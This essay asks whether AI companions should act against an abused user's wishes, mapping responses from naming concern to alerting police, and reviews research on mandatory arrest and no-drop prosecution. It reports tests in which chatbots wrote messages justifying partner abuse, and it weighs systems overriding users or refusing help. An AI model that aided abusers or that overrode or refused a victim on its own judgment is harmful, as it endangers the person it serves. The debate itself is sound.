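# Should AI systems intervene in users' harmful relationships against their stated wishes?

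## What counts as intervening, and whose wishes are at stake?

Intimate partner violence (IPV), often called domestic abuse, is physical, sexual, psychological or economic harm by a current or former partner. Victims have long told friends, doctors and hotlines about it, often in confidence. Some now tell chatbots. *The Use of AI Chatbots in Domestic Violence and Sexual Assault Contexts* (2026), a Princeton thesis, describes victims who turn to them for emotional support and legal advice. What should an AI system, or the company that runs it, do when a user describes abuse but does not want anyone to act on it?

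Suppose an adult user, Dana, talks most evenings with an AI companion. One night she mentions that her partner checks her phone and has choked her once. She adds that she is not leaving him and wants nobody to know. That last remark is her stated wish, meaning what she says she wants done or not done. It may differ from what she would want if she were free of fear or better informed, and much of the dispute over cases like hers is about that difference.

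### What Dana has described

Choking is violence on any definition, and clinicians treat it as a warning of worse violence. In *Sex Differences in Intimate Partner Violence Lethality Risk Screening Administration and Outcomes*, clinicians screened 55,482 patients for the risk that a partner might kill them. They asked whether the partner had choked or strangled the patient in the past six months, whether the patient believed the partner might kill them, and whether the abuse had become more frequent or more severe. A yes to any question counted as a positive screen. 27.9% of women and 13.3% of men screened positive, and 4.0% of all patients reported choking. A positive screen doesn't mean the partner will kill the patient, but the questions show how much Dana has left out. For example, she said "once" but didn't say when, which a clinician would want to know.

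Phone checking is harder to interpret. A partner who looks through someone's phone may only be jealous, or the checking may be part of coercive control, a pattern of isolation, surveillance, threats and rules by which one partner dominates the other, with or without physical violence. The UK government's *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), the statutory guidance for England and Wales, lists "restricting and checking phone use" among such behaviours. Coercive control has been a crime there since 2015. To count as an offence, the behaviour must be repeated or continuous and have a serious effect on the victim, and the abuser must have known, or ought to have known, that it would. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Coercive control* also describes a pattern of behaviour, and adds that the separate acts can look harmless to an outsider.

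AIHW quotes two survivors whose accounts show why this matters for a chatbot. One had a partner who read her texts, answered her emails and stood in the background telling her what to say on the phone. A partner like that may well read what the chatbot writes. The other survivor's partner told her that if she went to the police, they would put her in a psychiatric institution and she would lose her son. "I want nobody to know" means something different after such a threat. But the UK government warns that separation is itself a significant risk factor, and that some victims stay because they judge leaving to be more dangerous for them or their children. Dana's refusal could come from terror or from a sound judgment of her own situation, and the chatbot would see the same words in either case.

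Her situation is common. According to WHO's *Violence against women* (2026), 24.7% of women aged 15 and over who have ever had a partner have suffered physical or sexual violence from a husband or male partner at least once. In the previous twelve months, 316 million women, or 11% of those aged 15 or older, had suffered it, according to a WHO release republished by the South African Medical Research Council. Both figures come from WHO's *Violence against women prevalence estimates, 2023* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2000 to 2023. WHO thinks the true numbers are probably much higher, because stigma keeps people from answering. The headline figures also leave out psychological abuse and controlling behaviour, which WHO includes in its definition of intimate partner violence, so Dana would not have appeared in them until the night he choked her. Men are victims too. In the survey for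 England and Wales that the UK government cites, 29.3% of women and 14.1% of men had experienced domestic abuse, which includes abuse by relatives.

### What an assistant or a companion may know

An AI assistant is a general-purpose program, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. An AI companion is a chatbot designed for a continuing personal relationship with the user, such as Replika or Character.AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots and simple voice-activated speakers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, New York's earlier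 law also refers to whether the chatbot keeps a user's history and starts conversations unprompted.

The line between the two is not sharp, since plenty of people confide in a general assistant. But companions invite confidences by design. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) describes experiments by Lee and colleagues in which a chatbot that disclosed things about itself drew deeper disclosures from users on sensitive subjects. A company that builds a product to draw out secrets has little excuse for being unprepared when it hears one like Dana's. (A few chatbots exist for victims in particular. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends one of them, Ruth, as Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, note.)

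What the system knows about a user depends on what its maker lets it keep and what the user connects to it. With memory on, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved details, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer version that builds its picture of the user in the background from many conversations, without being asked to remember anything. Gemini users can similarly choose to link Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, as Woodward (2026) explains in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. So an assistant might connect the choking that Dana mentions tonight with a remark from March about a sore throat, or with an apologetic email from her partner. OpenAI is working in this direction, with updates meant to catch risk that emerges gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

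ChatGPT's memory poses a risk in Dana's house that it doesn't in most others. ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers, and may list the past chats or emails behind an answer. These features are sensible for privacy, but they also mean that a man who already checks her phone could find a summary of the choking. Dana can select "Don't mention this again", but OpenAI explains that this only reduces future references and doesn't delete the original chat. Turning memory off doesn't end every use of context either, because the company still makes limited use of it for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

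### A ladder of responses

"Intervening" can mean anything from expressing concern in a single sentence to calling the police. The options can be ordered roughly by how far they reach beyond the conversation. "Escalating" here means moving to an option that reaches further, and "overriding" means acting on someone's behalf in a way they have refused.

| Response | What it would mean for Dana | Her stated wish |
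|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer only what she asked | She wants help with a birthday message to her partner and gets it | Respected |
| 2. Name the concern | The companion tells her that choking is dangerous, even once | May displease her |
| 3. Offer resources | It gives her a hotline number or offers safety planning | May displease her |
| 4. Repeat the concern after she says stop | It returns to the choking the next evening | Overrides her wish about the conversation, but nobody else learns anything |
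| 5. Withhold help with a plan | It declines to help her write to her sister that all is well | Displeases her, but she can still write the message |
| 6. Send the conversation to human review | An employee or contractor reads it | Overrides, unless she has truly agreed to review |
| 7. Alert a chosen contact | Her sister gets a message | Overrides, unless she gave advance consent and has not withdrawn it |
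| 8. Alert the police | Officers may come to the door | Overrides |

Safety planning, on the third rung, means working out practical steps with a victim to reduce the danger, whether she stays or leaves. Advance consent, on the seventh rung, is permission given beforehand for a specified step, such as alerting a named person.

Several of these entries are open to dispute. Repeating a concern after Dana has asked for silence is an override, though a mild one, since she can close the app. It may also lead her to stop confiding in the only place where she has mentioned the choking. OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of an instruction that ChatGPT's memory should follow. That is the right default if Stan is a tedious ex, but if he is the man who choked her, following it would mean disregarding the most important information the system has.

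Withholding help is a weaker intervention than it may seem, because Dana can still do what she planned without the system. But a refusal can hurt her more than some of the steps above it on the ladder. Suppose the message to her sister keeps her partner calm until the weekend, when she plans to visit a lawyer. A system that refuses to help with the "lie" would then damage a safety plan it did not recognise.

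Dana said *nobody*, and that includes a human reviewer at a technology company. Companies would be most likely to dispute this entry. They could argue that the user accepted terms of service, and that review by someone bound to confidentiality is hardly "telling someone". But few people read those terms, so accepting them is weak consent to have a person read about one's own strangling. The chosen contact raises a different problem. If Dana named her sister in January and says in June that nobody must know, her two wishes conflict, and her advance consent does not by itself settle which should take priority.

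The first five rungs of the ladder differ from the rest because they involve only Dana and the AI system. If the system makes a mistake, it can apologise and do better the next evening. From the sixth rung, human review, upward, another person also has Dana's information, and that cannot be undone.

### Whose wish is it?

So far the user has been the victim, an adult who speaks for herself. If any of that changes, the same eight responses need to be judged differently.

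Suppose that Dana's partner is the one typing. His wish for secrecy deserves far less weight than the same wish from Dana, because he wants to hide his conduct, not to control his own life. A system can refuse to help him without overriding any wish of hers, but many do not refuse. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested six AI systems with 1,600 prompts each, asking for first-person messages that justified digital abuse such as tracking, threats or sharing intimate images. Four of the systems refused fewer than 1%, while ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%. The researchers then gave those two stricter systems 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except for the target, who was a wife or other partner in one version and a stranger or acquaintance in the other. ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when the target was a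 partner, and Claude 10.8 times. The tests date from December 2025, and the researchers chose the pairs from the kinds of prompt that had already slipped through, so these multiples do not describe everyday use. Even so, a system should be stricter when the target is a partner, and these two were more lenient. All six systems were able to refuse such requests, since they rejected almost everything when the researchers opened the prompt with a notice that it fell under a European directive on violence against women.

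Refusing him is simple, but it is harder to decide whether the company should call the police if he confesses to the choking. Dana has not refused, but nobody has asked her, and the Dana in the opening case would have said no.

Users won't always say whether they are the victim or the abuser. The UK government warns police that both parties may claim to be the victim, that some perpetrators present themselves as distressed, and that a real victim may seem aggressive. Abusers can also use chatbots deliberately to do harm. CARE's *AI Chatbots can help abusers harass women, warns Refuge* (2026) reports research by the charity Refuge, which found that chatbots can help abusers stalk and harass their victims and evade a police investigation. A man could pose as his partner to find out how she might get away.

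A child in the home also changes the question, because Dana can accept a risk to herself, but it is much less clear that she can accept one for a six-year-old. The law in England and Wales treats children as victims in their own right if they see, hear or experience the effects of abuse and are related to either adult. WHO links such homes to behavioural and emotional disturbance in children and to higher infant and child mortality. Harm to children is the strongest ground for overriding a parent's wishes, but it is also very broad. If living in the home alone were enough to justify an alert, almost every abused parent would lose any say, so a workable rule has to distinguish a child who is exposed to abuse from one who is in immediate danger.

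Finally, the user may be a minor. WHO estimates that more than one in five girls aged 15 to 19 who have had a partner have experienced physical or sexual violence from one. Adults routinely override the wishes of fifteen-year-olds, often rightly, and some companies give parents a degree of control. OpenAI, for example, lets them manage memory settings on linked teen accounts. A California law imposes extra duties toward users whom a company knows to be minors, such as reminding them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human. The law's crisis protocol, which applies to users of any age, covers suicide and self-harm but does not mention partner abuse. Telling a parent is not always safe either, since a girl may have hidden the relationship because she fears what will happen at home if her parents learn of it.

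### The nearest precedents

No one has yet run a trial in which chatbots report the abuse of some users and not others, but institutions have long acted for adult victims whether or not they agree. Mandatory arrest rules require police to make an arrest when they have probable cause to believe domestic violence occurred, whatever the victim wants. Under no-drop prosecution policies, prosecutors continue a domestic violence case even if the victim asks them to drop it. Mandatory reporting laws require certain professionals to report abuse or injuries to the authorities, with or without the person's consent.

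These are the best precedents available because they raised Dana's question for real people on a large scale, and because researchers studied the results, using randomised experiments in the case of arrest. They are also mainstream policies. In *Mandatory Arrest for Domestic Violence*, a review for the Washington State legislature, Miller and Kelley (2022) counted 23 American jurisdictions that required arrest as of 2019, 23 that left it to the officer's discretion, and five that encouraged it.

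The first weak point in the comparison is power. Police can remove a violent man from the house tonight, and a court can order him to stay away. An AI company can only pass on what it has read, and someone else has to provide any protection. An alert may never lead to an arrest, so it would be a mistake to assume it has the same benefits.

The second difference is evidence. An officer usually arrives at a known address after an incident, and can look for bruises or a broken door and speak to each person separately. A chatbot has one person's private account and can't question anyone else. That account may be true, partial, or, especially on a companion app, part of a story the user is making up. Prama and colleagues found that current models differ widely in whether they classify the same written account as abuse. Mandatory reporting is a closer comparison because someone has also confided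 in private, but a doctor can still examine the patient's neck for injuries.

The alternatives to intervening also differ. Police officers who make no arrest soon leave, while an AI companion that sends no alert can still ask the user the next evening when the choking happened and whether it is getting worse. An override therefore has to work better than months of possible conversation, whereas an arrest only had to work better than a warning or separating the couple for a few hours.

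In one respect, though, the state's policies are more than an analogy, because police who receive an alert must follow them. Where arrest is mandatory, officers who answer a call about Dana and find probable cause of recent violence must arrest her partner, whatever she tells them. If the choking was last year and she denies it, they may have no grounds for an arrest. They would then leave her at home with her partner, who would now know that she had told someone about the choking.

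## What happens when police must arrest whatever the victim wants?

In the 1960s and 1970s, American police who answered a call about a violent husband usually left without arresting him. Observers in Boston, Washington and Chicago in 1966 found that officers made arrests in 17% of violent misdemeanours, the less serious crimes that include most domestic assaults. Psychologists wanted officers to mediate between couples, women's groups wanted them to make arrests, and nobody had good evidence about which approach left victims safer. *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* (Sherman and Berk, 1984) reported the first attempt to answer that question by assigning police responses at random.

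### The Minneapolis experiment

From March 1981 to August 1982, a group of Minneapolis officers carried pads of report forms in three colours, shuffled in advance. When they reached a minor domestic assault, the colour of the top form determined whether they arrested the suspect, sent him away for eight hours, or gave the couple some form of advice. A case qualified if both people were present, police had probable cause to believe that a spouse or cohabitant had committed an assault in the past four hours, and there was no severe injury. The officers turned in 314 cases, and researchers followed each one for six months through police records and interviews with victims.

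According to police records, 10% of the men in the arrest group were violent again within six months, compared with 19% in the advice group and 24% of those whom officers sent away. Miller and Kelley combine the last two groups and compare 10% with 22%. In the victims' own accounts, arrest again had the lowest rate of repeat violence, but advice had the highest. The percentages come from a statistical model that adjusts for factors such as the suspects' prior arrests. Other accounts of the same experiment report a smaller difference, such as 14% against 21% in Maxwell, Garner and Fagan's *The Preventive Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence* (2002).

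The experiment had serious weaknesses, most of which Sherman and Berk disclosed. Officers could see which response came next before deciding whether a case qualified, so they could leave out a case if they disliked that response. The researchers planned to ride along to watch for this, but eligible cases were too rare for this to work. Three officers supplied almost 28% of the cases. Interviewers reached only 62% of the victims, and fewer than half completed all twelve follow-ups. Officers also arrested 45 of the 222 men randomly assigned to a milder response, sometimes because a man refused to leave.

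Sherman and Berk concluded that police should probably make an arrest in most domestic violence cases. They added that one experiment did not show that police should arrest every suspect, and they asked for tests in other cities.

### How the laws spread

Legislatures acted before those tests were done. Brower (2026), in *Laws Enacted Will Stay Enacted*, counts two states with mandatory arrest statutes in 1984 and twenty-two by 1991. A lawsuit, as well as the experiment, encouraged these laws. For nine months Tracey Thurman, of Torrington, Connecticut, had told the police that her estranged husband was threatening to kill her. In 1983 he stabbed her repeatedly, then kicked her in the head in front of an officer. Police arrested him only when he approached her again as she lay on a stretcher. She sued the city and won $2.3 million. Police departments could now see what failing to act might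 cost them, and the experiment, which 107 newspapers had covered, seemed to show that they should make arrests.

Sherman and Cohn (1990), in *Effects of Research on Legal Policy in the Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment*, report that publicity about the experiment appears to have changed how police departments made arrests. Critics thought the researchers should have repeated the experiment before promoting it. One critic, Lempert, suggested that the researchers should not have publicised it at all, according to *The Impact of Research on Legal Policy*. Congress still provided about $120 million over three years, under the Violence Against Women Act of 1994, for places that adopted mandatory arrest or policies favouring arrest.

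Most of the women whose cases drove this change had asked for help and failed to get it. Thurman had gone to the police repeatedly. The twelve women who sued the New York police in the 1970s complained that officers wouldn't arrest their husbands. Requiring officers to arrest is a natural remedy, but the rule also applies when women ask them not to.

Many supporters regarded that as an advantage. As Brower recounts, they argued that an abuser gains nothing by bullying his partner into sending the police away if she has no power to do so. This is a good argument, and Thurman's later testimony to Congress supports it. She said she had never had her husband arrested because he had threatened to kill her if she called the police. But a rule about what officers do once they arrive doesn't protect a woman who is afraid to call them.

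### Five more cities

Researchers and police repeated the experiment in Omaha, Charlotte, Milwaukee, Colorado Springs and Dade County, Florida. They corrected its biggest flaw by requiring officers to decide whether a case qualified before they learned the result of the lottery.

None of the five cities reproduced the Minneapolis result. Miller and Kelley, in their 2022 review for Washington State, converted the findings to a common scale on which zero means that arrest made no difference and a negative number means less repeat violence. The effect was −0.56 in Minneapolis, −0.06 in Dade County, 0.00 in Colorado Springs, 0.04 in Omaha and 0.11 in Charlotte. Chance could easily account for each of the last four results, and for Milwaukee's. Across all six trials, the average effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Miller and Kelley concluded that mandatory arrest probably neither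 increases nor decreases repeat violence compared with other police responses.

Maxwell and colleagues reanalysed the five replications' 4,032 cases of men assaulting their female partners, counting new offences from victims' interviews as well as police records. Arrest modestly reduced later offences against the same woman, by similar amounts in every city. This is compatible with the other finding, because a small benefit can be detectable in thousands of individual cases that include victims' reports but not in an average of six published results that come mostly from police files. Even so, a man's arrest record predicted his later behaviour better than whether police arrested him this time. Offences against the same victim also generally declined during the follow-up, and the effect of arrest was modest by comparison.

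The average effect of arrest can hide opposite effects on different men. Analyses of the Milwaukee and Dade County trials found that arrest reduced repeat violence by men with jobs but roughly doubled it among men without jobs. In other data, arrest had no effect on repeat violence by unemployed men. The usual explanation is that a man with a job has more to lose from an arrest, while a man without one may just come home angrier. If that is right, requiring arrest in every case protects some women but endangers others, who are poorer on average.

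The Minneapolis results are hard to reconcile with the theory that arrest provokes jobless men. Among the cases there in which researchers interviewed the victim, 60% of suspects were unemployed, yet arrest worked better in Minneapolis than anywhere else. In the replications that Maxwell and colleagues pooled, more than 70% of suspects had jobs, and the benefit was small. The difference between employed and unemployed men may still be real, but the evidence is too weak for an officer, let alone an AI company, to judge which partners it would be safe to report.

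### The deaths in Milwaukee

The most disturbing result in this research concerns the victims' survival. In 1987 and 1988, Milwaukee police responded to minor domestic assaults with one of three measures, assigned at random: a warning, an arrest with a few hours in custody, or an arrest with a longer stay averaging eleven hours. They carried out the assigned measure in 98% of cases, the highest rate in any of the six trials. Twenty-three years later, researchers searched state and national death records for all 1,125 victims.

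Ninety-one victims had died. The death rate was 92.8 per 1,000 among victims whose partners police had arrested and 56.6 per 1,000 among those whose partners had received a warning, which means the risk was 64% higher in the arrest group. It was 98% higher among Black victims, who made up 70% of the total, and 9% higher among white victims. Only three of the 91 deaths were homicides, and the homicide rate was the same in both groups. Most of the victims had died of heart disease and other illnesses.

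If arresting a man for a few hours really shortens his partner's life by this much, the case for mandatory arrest is much weaker. The finding is worth taking seriously because police followed the lottery closely, death is hard to misreport, and the excess mortality was larger after the long arrests (87%) than after the short ones (40%), as we would expect if arrest were causing the deaths.

But the result rests on few deaths. The death rates imply about 70 in the arrest groups and 21 in the warning group. Four more deaths among the warned would have cut the excess from 64% to about 38%. The researchers' margin of error runs from a 2% higher risk to a 163% higher risk. The lottery also left some differences between the groups by chance, such as in how many victims had themselves been arrested. Adjusting for those differences raised the estimated excess to 85%, so they don't explain the result.

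The data cannot show that arrest affected Black and white victims differently. For white victims, the plausible effect of arrest ranges from about half the risk of death to 2.4 times the risk, which includes the near-doubling found among Black victims. The evidence for the most striking comparison is even weaker. Of 125 Black victims with jobs whose partners police arrested, 14 died, while none died among the 67 whose partners received a warning. At the warning group's overall death rate, one would expect about four deaths among 67 people, so much of the contrast comes from having none. Four of the researchers' 22 such comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The researchers said openly that this analysis was exploratory and that they had not predicted any of these results.

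It is also unclear how the arrests could have caused the deaths. The researchers suggested that watching police handcuff a partner might cause lasting traumatic stress, which other studies link to heart disease. But the last interviews with these women took place about six months after the police came, and nobody measured their stress, their health or their later relationships. Researchers could also search death records for the victims in Charlotte, Omaha and Dade County, which would do more to settle the question than any further analysis of Milwaukee, but no one seems to have published such a study.

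Brower treats the Milwaukee result as an established harm of arrest, but one exploratory study cannot support that conclusion. The result still deserves some weight because it is the only long-term evidence on victims' lives from a randomised trial of arrest, and in that trial no group of victims clearly lived longer because police had arrested their partners.

### A different answer from England

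*Deterrence or Backlash*, a study published in January 2026 by the economists Amaral, Dahl and colleagues, points the other way. It examined 124,216 emergency calls about domestic violence in the West Midlands, the English county that includes Birmingham, and found that an arrest reduced the chance of another such call from the same address within a year by 51%.

But in a simple comparison of their cases, households where police made an arrest were just as likely to call again as households where they didn't. This comparison is misleading because police arrest the more dangerous men, who are more likely to be violent again whatever the police do. If those men start out at twice the risk of the others and arrest halves it, arrest will appear to have no effect.

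The economists got around this with a statistical instrument, something that changes who gets arrested but doesn't otherwise affect what happens next. Their instrument was which patrol happened to be free. Suppose two similar calls come in from the same neighbourhood on the same kind of night. One goes to a patrol that arrests someone in 6% of its domestic calls, the other to a patrol that does so in 1%. The dispatcher sends whoever can get there soonest and knows little about the household, so the homes that get the strict patrol should be about as dangerous as those that get the lenient one. If fewer repeat calls come from the homes that got the strict patrol, the extra arrests are the likely reason.

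When a patrol's arrest rate was one percentage point higher, the chance that it arrested the suspect in a given case rose by 0.72 points, and the chance of a repeat call fell by 0.35 points. Dividing 0.35 by 0.72 gives about 0.49, so each additional arrest lowered the chance of a repeat call by about 49 percentage points. Without an arrest, the men in question had a 96% chance of being the subject of another call, so an arrest cut that chance roughly in half.

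This works only if strict and lenient patrols don't differ in other ways that matter. Strict patrols might also be better at collecting evidence, for instance, or spend longer with the victim. Amaral and colleagues tested several such differences, including how often a patrol's cases led to an investigation and how long its officers stayed, and the estimate barely changed.

A more worrying explanation is that the women had learned not to call. A man who comes home from the police station and threatens his partner could produce the same drop in calls. The economists checked this in two ways. A frightened woman would presumably put up with more before calling again, so the remaining calls should be more serious. But severe repeat calls fell by 67%, while less serious ones did not fall at all. Intimidation should also silence victims more than neighbours, who can report anonymously. But repeat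 calls from third parties fell by 57%, compared with 36% for calls from victims. The second difference is small enough to be chance, so the first test is the stronger evidence. Together they make it unlikely that calls fell because women were afraid to make them, although neither test would detect a man who stopped hitting his partner and began controlling her more tightly in ways that neighbours can't hear.

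Much of the benefit came within 48 hours. Without an arrest, 23% of these households would have called again in that time, and arrest prevented nearly all of those calls, presumably because many of the men were in custody or had cooled off. Arrest also appears to have reduced calls in later months, but the estimate for the second half of the year is too imprecise to rule out chance. Arrest also raised a man's chance of facing a criminal charge from 2% to about 12%.

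The 51% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 13% to 89%, and it applies only to the 4% or so of cases in which a strict patrol would have made an arrest and a lenient one would not. Police arrested someone in only 3.1% of the calls, and the economists estimate that in 94% no patrol would have done so. The men in the 4% were more likely than average to have faced earlier charges, and without an arrest almost all would have been the subject of another call within the year. Amaral and colleagues think police in the West Midlands should arrest more often, but they warn against assuming the same for the United States, where police already arrest much more readily.

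### Were the older trials wrong?

It is tempting to conclude that the American experiments missed an effect that better statistics would have found. Amaral and colleagues lean in this direction, citing work by the economist Joshua Angrist, who argued in 2006 that disobedience by officers had made arrest look less effective than it was. (The original outcome data were no longer available, so he had to use simulated data to make the point.)

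This happened in Minneapolis, where officers arrested about 20% of the men whom the lottery had assigned to a milder response, probably the most difficult ones. If researchers sort the cases by what officers did, these men make the arrest group look worse. Sorting by what the lottery required avoids that problem but creates a milder one, because some men in the "no arrest" group were arrested and the two groups therefore differ less than they should. Angrist's remedy is to use the lottery as an instrument, as Amaral and colleagues used the patrols. The lottery raised the arrest rate by 79 points, from 20% to 99%, so dividing the difference between the groups by 0.79 makes the estimated effect of arrest about a quarter larger.

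So the correction matters for Minneapolis but would barely change the results of the replications. Officers in those trials departed from the lottery in only 6.7% of cases, according to Maxwell and colleagues, and the researchers already compared the men by the response the lottery had assigned. At that rate, the same correction would enlarge the estimates by about a seventh, so an effect near zero would stay near zero.

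A more likely explanation is that the studies looked at different men. The American trials covered ordinary minor assaults in which police had grounds for arrest. The English result comes from a narrow group of men who were nearly certain to be the subject of another call, in a place where police seldom arrest anyone. Arrest could easily help a great deal in the English group and very little in the American one. If so, officers do well to choose whom they arrest, which supports using arrest but not making it compulsory.

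### What the laws did

The trials compared police responses in individual cases. They didn't test whether mandatory arrest laws make a state safer, and studies of homicide figures have reached conflicting conclusions on that question. In 2009 Iyengar reported that such laws had increased intimate partner homicides by about 50%. In 2019 Chin and Cunningham found that mandatory arrest laws had no effect on these homicides, but that laws allowing officers to arrest without requiring it reduced them. Amaral and colleagues say that the later study overturned the earlier one, and Miller and Kelley relied on the later study because it covered the longest period. Iyengar's finding still circulates. Brower, for instance, gives the 50% figure in the main text and the contrary finding in a footnote.

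Miller and Kelley also found a national study in which domestic violence was no more or less common in states with mandatory arrest than elsewhere. These studies don't show that the laws greatly increased or reduced violence.

Mandatory arrest laws clearly changed who went to jail. Arrests for domestic violence rose, as intended, but arrests of women also rose sharply. Brower cites research in which women's share of these arrests rose from 4–12% to 15–30% after the laws took effect. Some of those women were no doubt abusers. But officers who must arrest someone, and who can't tell who started it, may arrest both people, which is known as dual arrest. In Connecticut in 1989, soon after the state adopted its law, about a third of 25,000 family violence arrests were dual arrests. Decades later, the state still had dual arrests in about 20% of the domestic cases that led to any arrest, compared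 with a national average of 7%.

This happened to Nora Harding, whose story Brower tells. Her boyfriend took her phone and pinned her to the bed, and she scratched his arm while trying to get the phone back. She was relieved when the police arrived, but they saw the scratches, arrested both her and her boyfriend, and took her to jail on a charge of domestic assault. The same thing could happen to Dana. If she clawed at her partner's hands while he choked her, an officer might find clearer marks on him than on her.

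Many states now tell officers to work out who the main aggressor is before they arrest anyone. Connecticut amended its law in 2018 to discourage dual arrests. According to Brower, such changes have reduced dual arrests and arrests of women, although no one has shown that they make later violence less likely.

Arresting the right person can also hurt the victim. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Examining the Effects of Arrest on Domestic Violence Survivors* collected accounts from survivors in New York State, who described unstable housing, money troubles, worse mental health and effects on their children. Some believed that their race, gender or sexuality had influenced how the police treated them. These accounts reveal harms that a count of repeat offences leaves out, though they can't show how often arrest causes them or how the same families would have fared without it. If a woman loses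 her home because her partner can no longer pay the rent, the arrest will still look like a success in the police data as long as nobody calls again. The institute concluded that survivors would benefit from a range of options or more say in what happens after police arrive.

### Why the laws remain

Scholars have largely turned against mandatory arrest. By 1992 Sherman, who ran the Minneapolis experiment, was comparing mandatory arrest to fighting fire with gasoline. Yet the laws have hardly changed. Brower finds that twelve states and the District of Columbia still require an arrest whenever there is probable cause, twelve more require one if the suspect has also violated a protective order, and six require one in certain other circumstances. Miller and Kelley classify the statutes differently and arrive at 23. Brower found no current proposal to repeal any of these laws. Congress dropped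 the word "mandate" from its grant programme in 2006, without formal debate.

Brower suggests that liability is part of the reason. Police groups opposed the laws at first, but an officer who follows a clear rule is hard to sue for doing nothing, and the groups have since stopped objecting. Victims' advocates have other priorities, and few politicians want to look soft on wife-beating. This explanation is partly guesswork but plausible, and an AI company would face similar pressure. After one terrible case in which it had stayed silent, the company might adopt a rule of always calling the police. That rule might protect the company in court whether or not it protected users, so the company would have little reason to drop it.

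### Arrests that the victim opposed

None of these studies isolates the effect of arresting a man against his partner's wishes, because the researchers did not separate victims who wanted an arrest from those who were unsure or begged officers not to make one. In Minneapolis, Sherman and Berk excluded cases in which the victim persistently demanded an arrest, but the remaining victims' reactions could still have ranged from relief to horror.

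The closest evidence comes from the English data, where neighbours and other third parties made two-thirds of the emergency calls. Arrest lowered the chance of a severe repeat call from 91% to about 17% when the victim had called, and from 69% to about 22% when someone else had. Amaral and colleagues ran this comparison to check for intimidation, but it also suggests that an arrest can help a woman who did not ask for one. We can't infer from it what happens when a woman has refused, because a victim who didn't call may have been unable to reach the phone and may have been glad to see the police.

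As with Dana, a victim's refusal can come from terror or from sound judgment. An arrest might help the women who refuse out of terror and endanger those who refuse out of sound judgment. A study that combines the two groups could show an average benefit and miss the harm. To tell the groups apart, researchers would have to ask victims what they wanted and why before the police acted, then follow them long enough to see who was right.

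The English officers were also free to listen to the victim, look at the state of the house and leave without arresting anyone, as they nearly always did. The 51% reduction is therefore evidence about arrests that some officers thought worthwhile. A mandatory law adds the arrests that officers would otherwise have decided against, sometimes because the victim gave them a good reason.

Finally, all the trials and the English study begin after someone has called the police, so they can't show whether knowing that an arrest is certain keeps people from calling. Miller and Kelley looked for research on whether mandatory arrest changes how often people report domestic violence and found none. If Dana knew that calling would put her partner in jail whatever she said, she might not call, and none of these studies would include her.

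## Are victims safer when they cannot stop a prosecution?

A prosecution can take months after the arrest, and many victims change their minds in that time. In studies from the 1970s and 1980s, between 50% and 90% of women whose husbands had been arrested for assaulting them asked for the charges to be dropped. Prosecutors usually agreed, since a case is hard to win if the main witness won't testify. Their policies became stricter as arrest policies did. *Love, hate and murder* (Aizer and Dal Bó, 2009) reports that only one of 50 large American cities had a no-drop policy in 1976, and all but six had one by 1996. *Evidence‐Based and Victim‐Centered Prosecutorial Policies* (Finn, 2013) reports a later survey of more than 200 domestic violence courts, in which nearly three quarters of prosecutors said they often or always went ahead whatever the victim wanted.

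Prosecutors mean different things by "no-drop". *A Comparison of Two Prosecution Policies in Cases of Intimate Partner Violence* (O'Sullivan, Davis and colleagues, 2007) describes offices that build a case from photographs, recordings of emergency calls and neighbours' testimony, so that the victim need not appear. Others order her to testify and threaten her with arrest if she stays away. Still others file charges, spend weeks trying to persuade her, and give up if she still refuses. Smith, Davis and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Efforts to Implement No-Drop Policies*, studied offices that had adopted the policy and concluded that it was more a philosophy than a strict rule. So most of the research compares prosecutors who lean towards overriding victims with those who lean towards deferring to them.

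Even so, this is the closest available test of whether a victim's power to say no keeps her safe. That power might endanger her if, as supporters of mandatory arrest argued, it gives her partner a reason to bully her. But she also knows him better than any prosecutor does, and a charge she can drop gives her something to bargain with.

### Wanting one's hands tied

The economists Aizer and Dal Bó add that the victim herself may want a rule that stops her from dropping the case. A smoker who wants to quit may welcome a higher tobacco tax because he doesn't trust himself not to smoke next week. A woman who wants to leave her partner tonight may know from experience that she will forgive him by the end of the month. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent, and a rule that binds her later choices a commitment device.

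Their model begins just after a man has assaulted his partner. The relationship is normally worth *m* to her, but the violence has temporarily lowered that value by *h*. Calling the police has an immediate value *r*, positive if officers calm or remove him and negative if the call mainly brings trouble. The model also lets her kill him, which leaves her worse off by a further *c*, because some women in violent relationships kill their partners. The table shows what each choice is worth to her that night, compared with no assault.

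| Her choice | If she can drop charges later | Under a no-drop policy |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −*h* | −*h* |
| Report him | *r* − *h* | *r* − *m* |
| Kill him | −*m* − *c* | −*m* − *c* |

The most important row is the middle one, some weeks later, when the shock has worn off and she values the relationship at *m* again. Continuing the case would end the relationship, so she drops the case. She can foresee this on the night of the assault, so she knows that reporting him won't end the relationship unless a no-drop policy keeps the case going.

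Suppose *m* is 10, *h* is 15 and *r* is −2. Doing nothing is worth −15 to her, and reporting him and later dropping the charges is worth −17, so she doesn't call. If she can't drop the charges, reporting is worth −12, so she calls. Now suppose the assault was so bad that *h* is 35, and *c* is 20. If she can drop charges, she would kill him, because that is worth −30 to her and doing nothing is worth −35. If she can't, she would report him, which is still worth −12. The model therefore predicts that no-drop policies will save the lives of some violent men.

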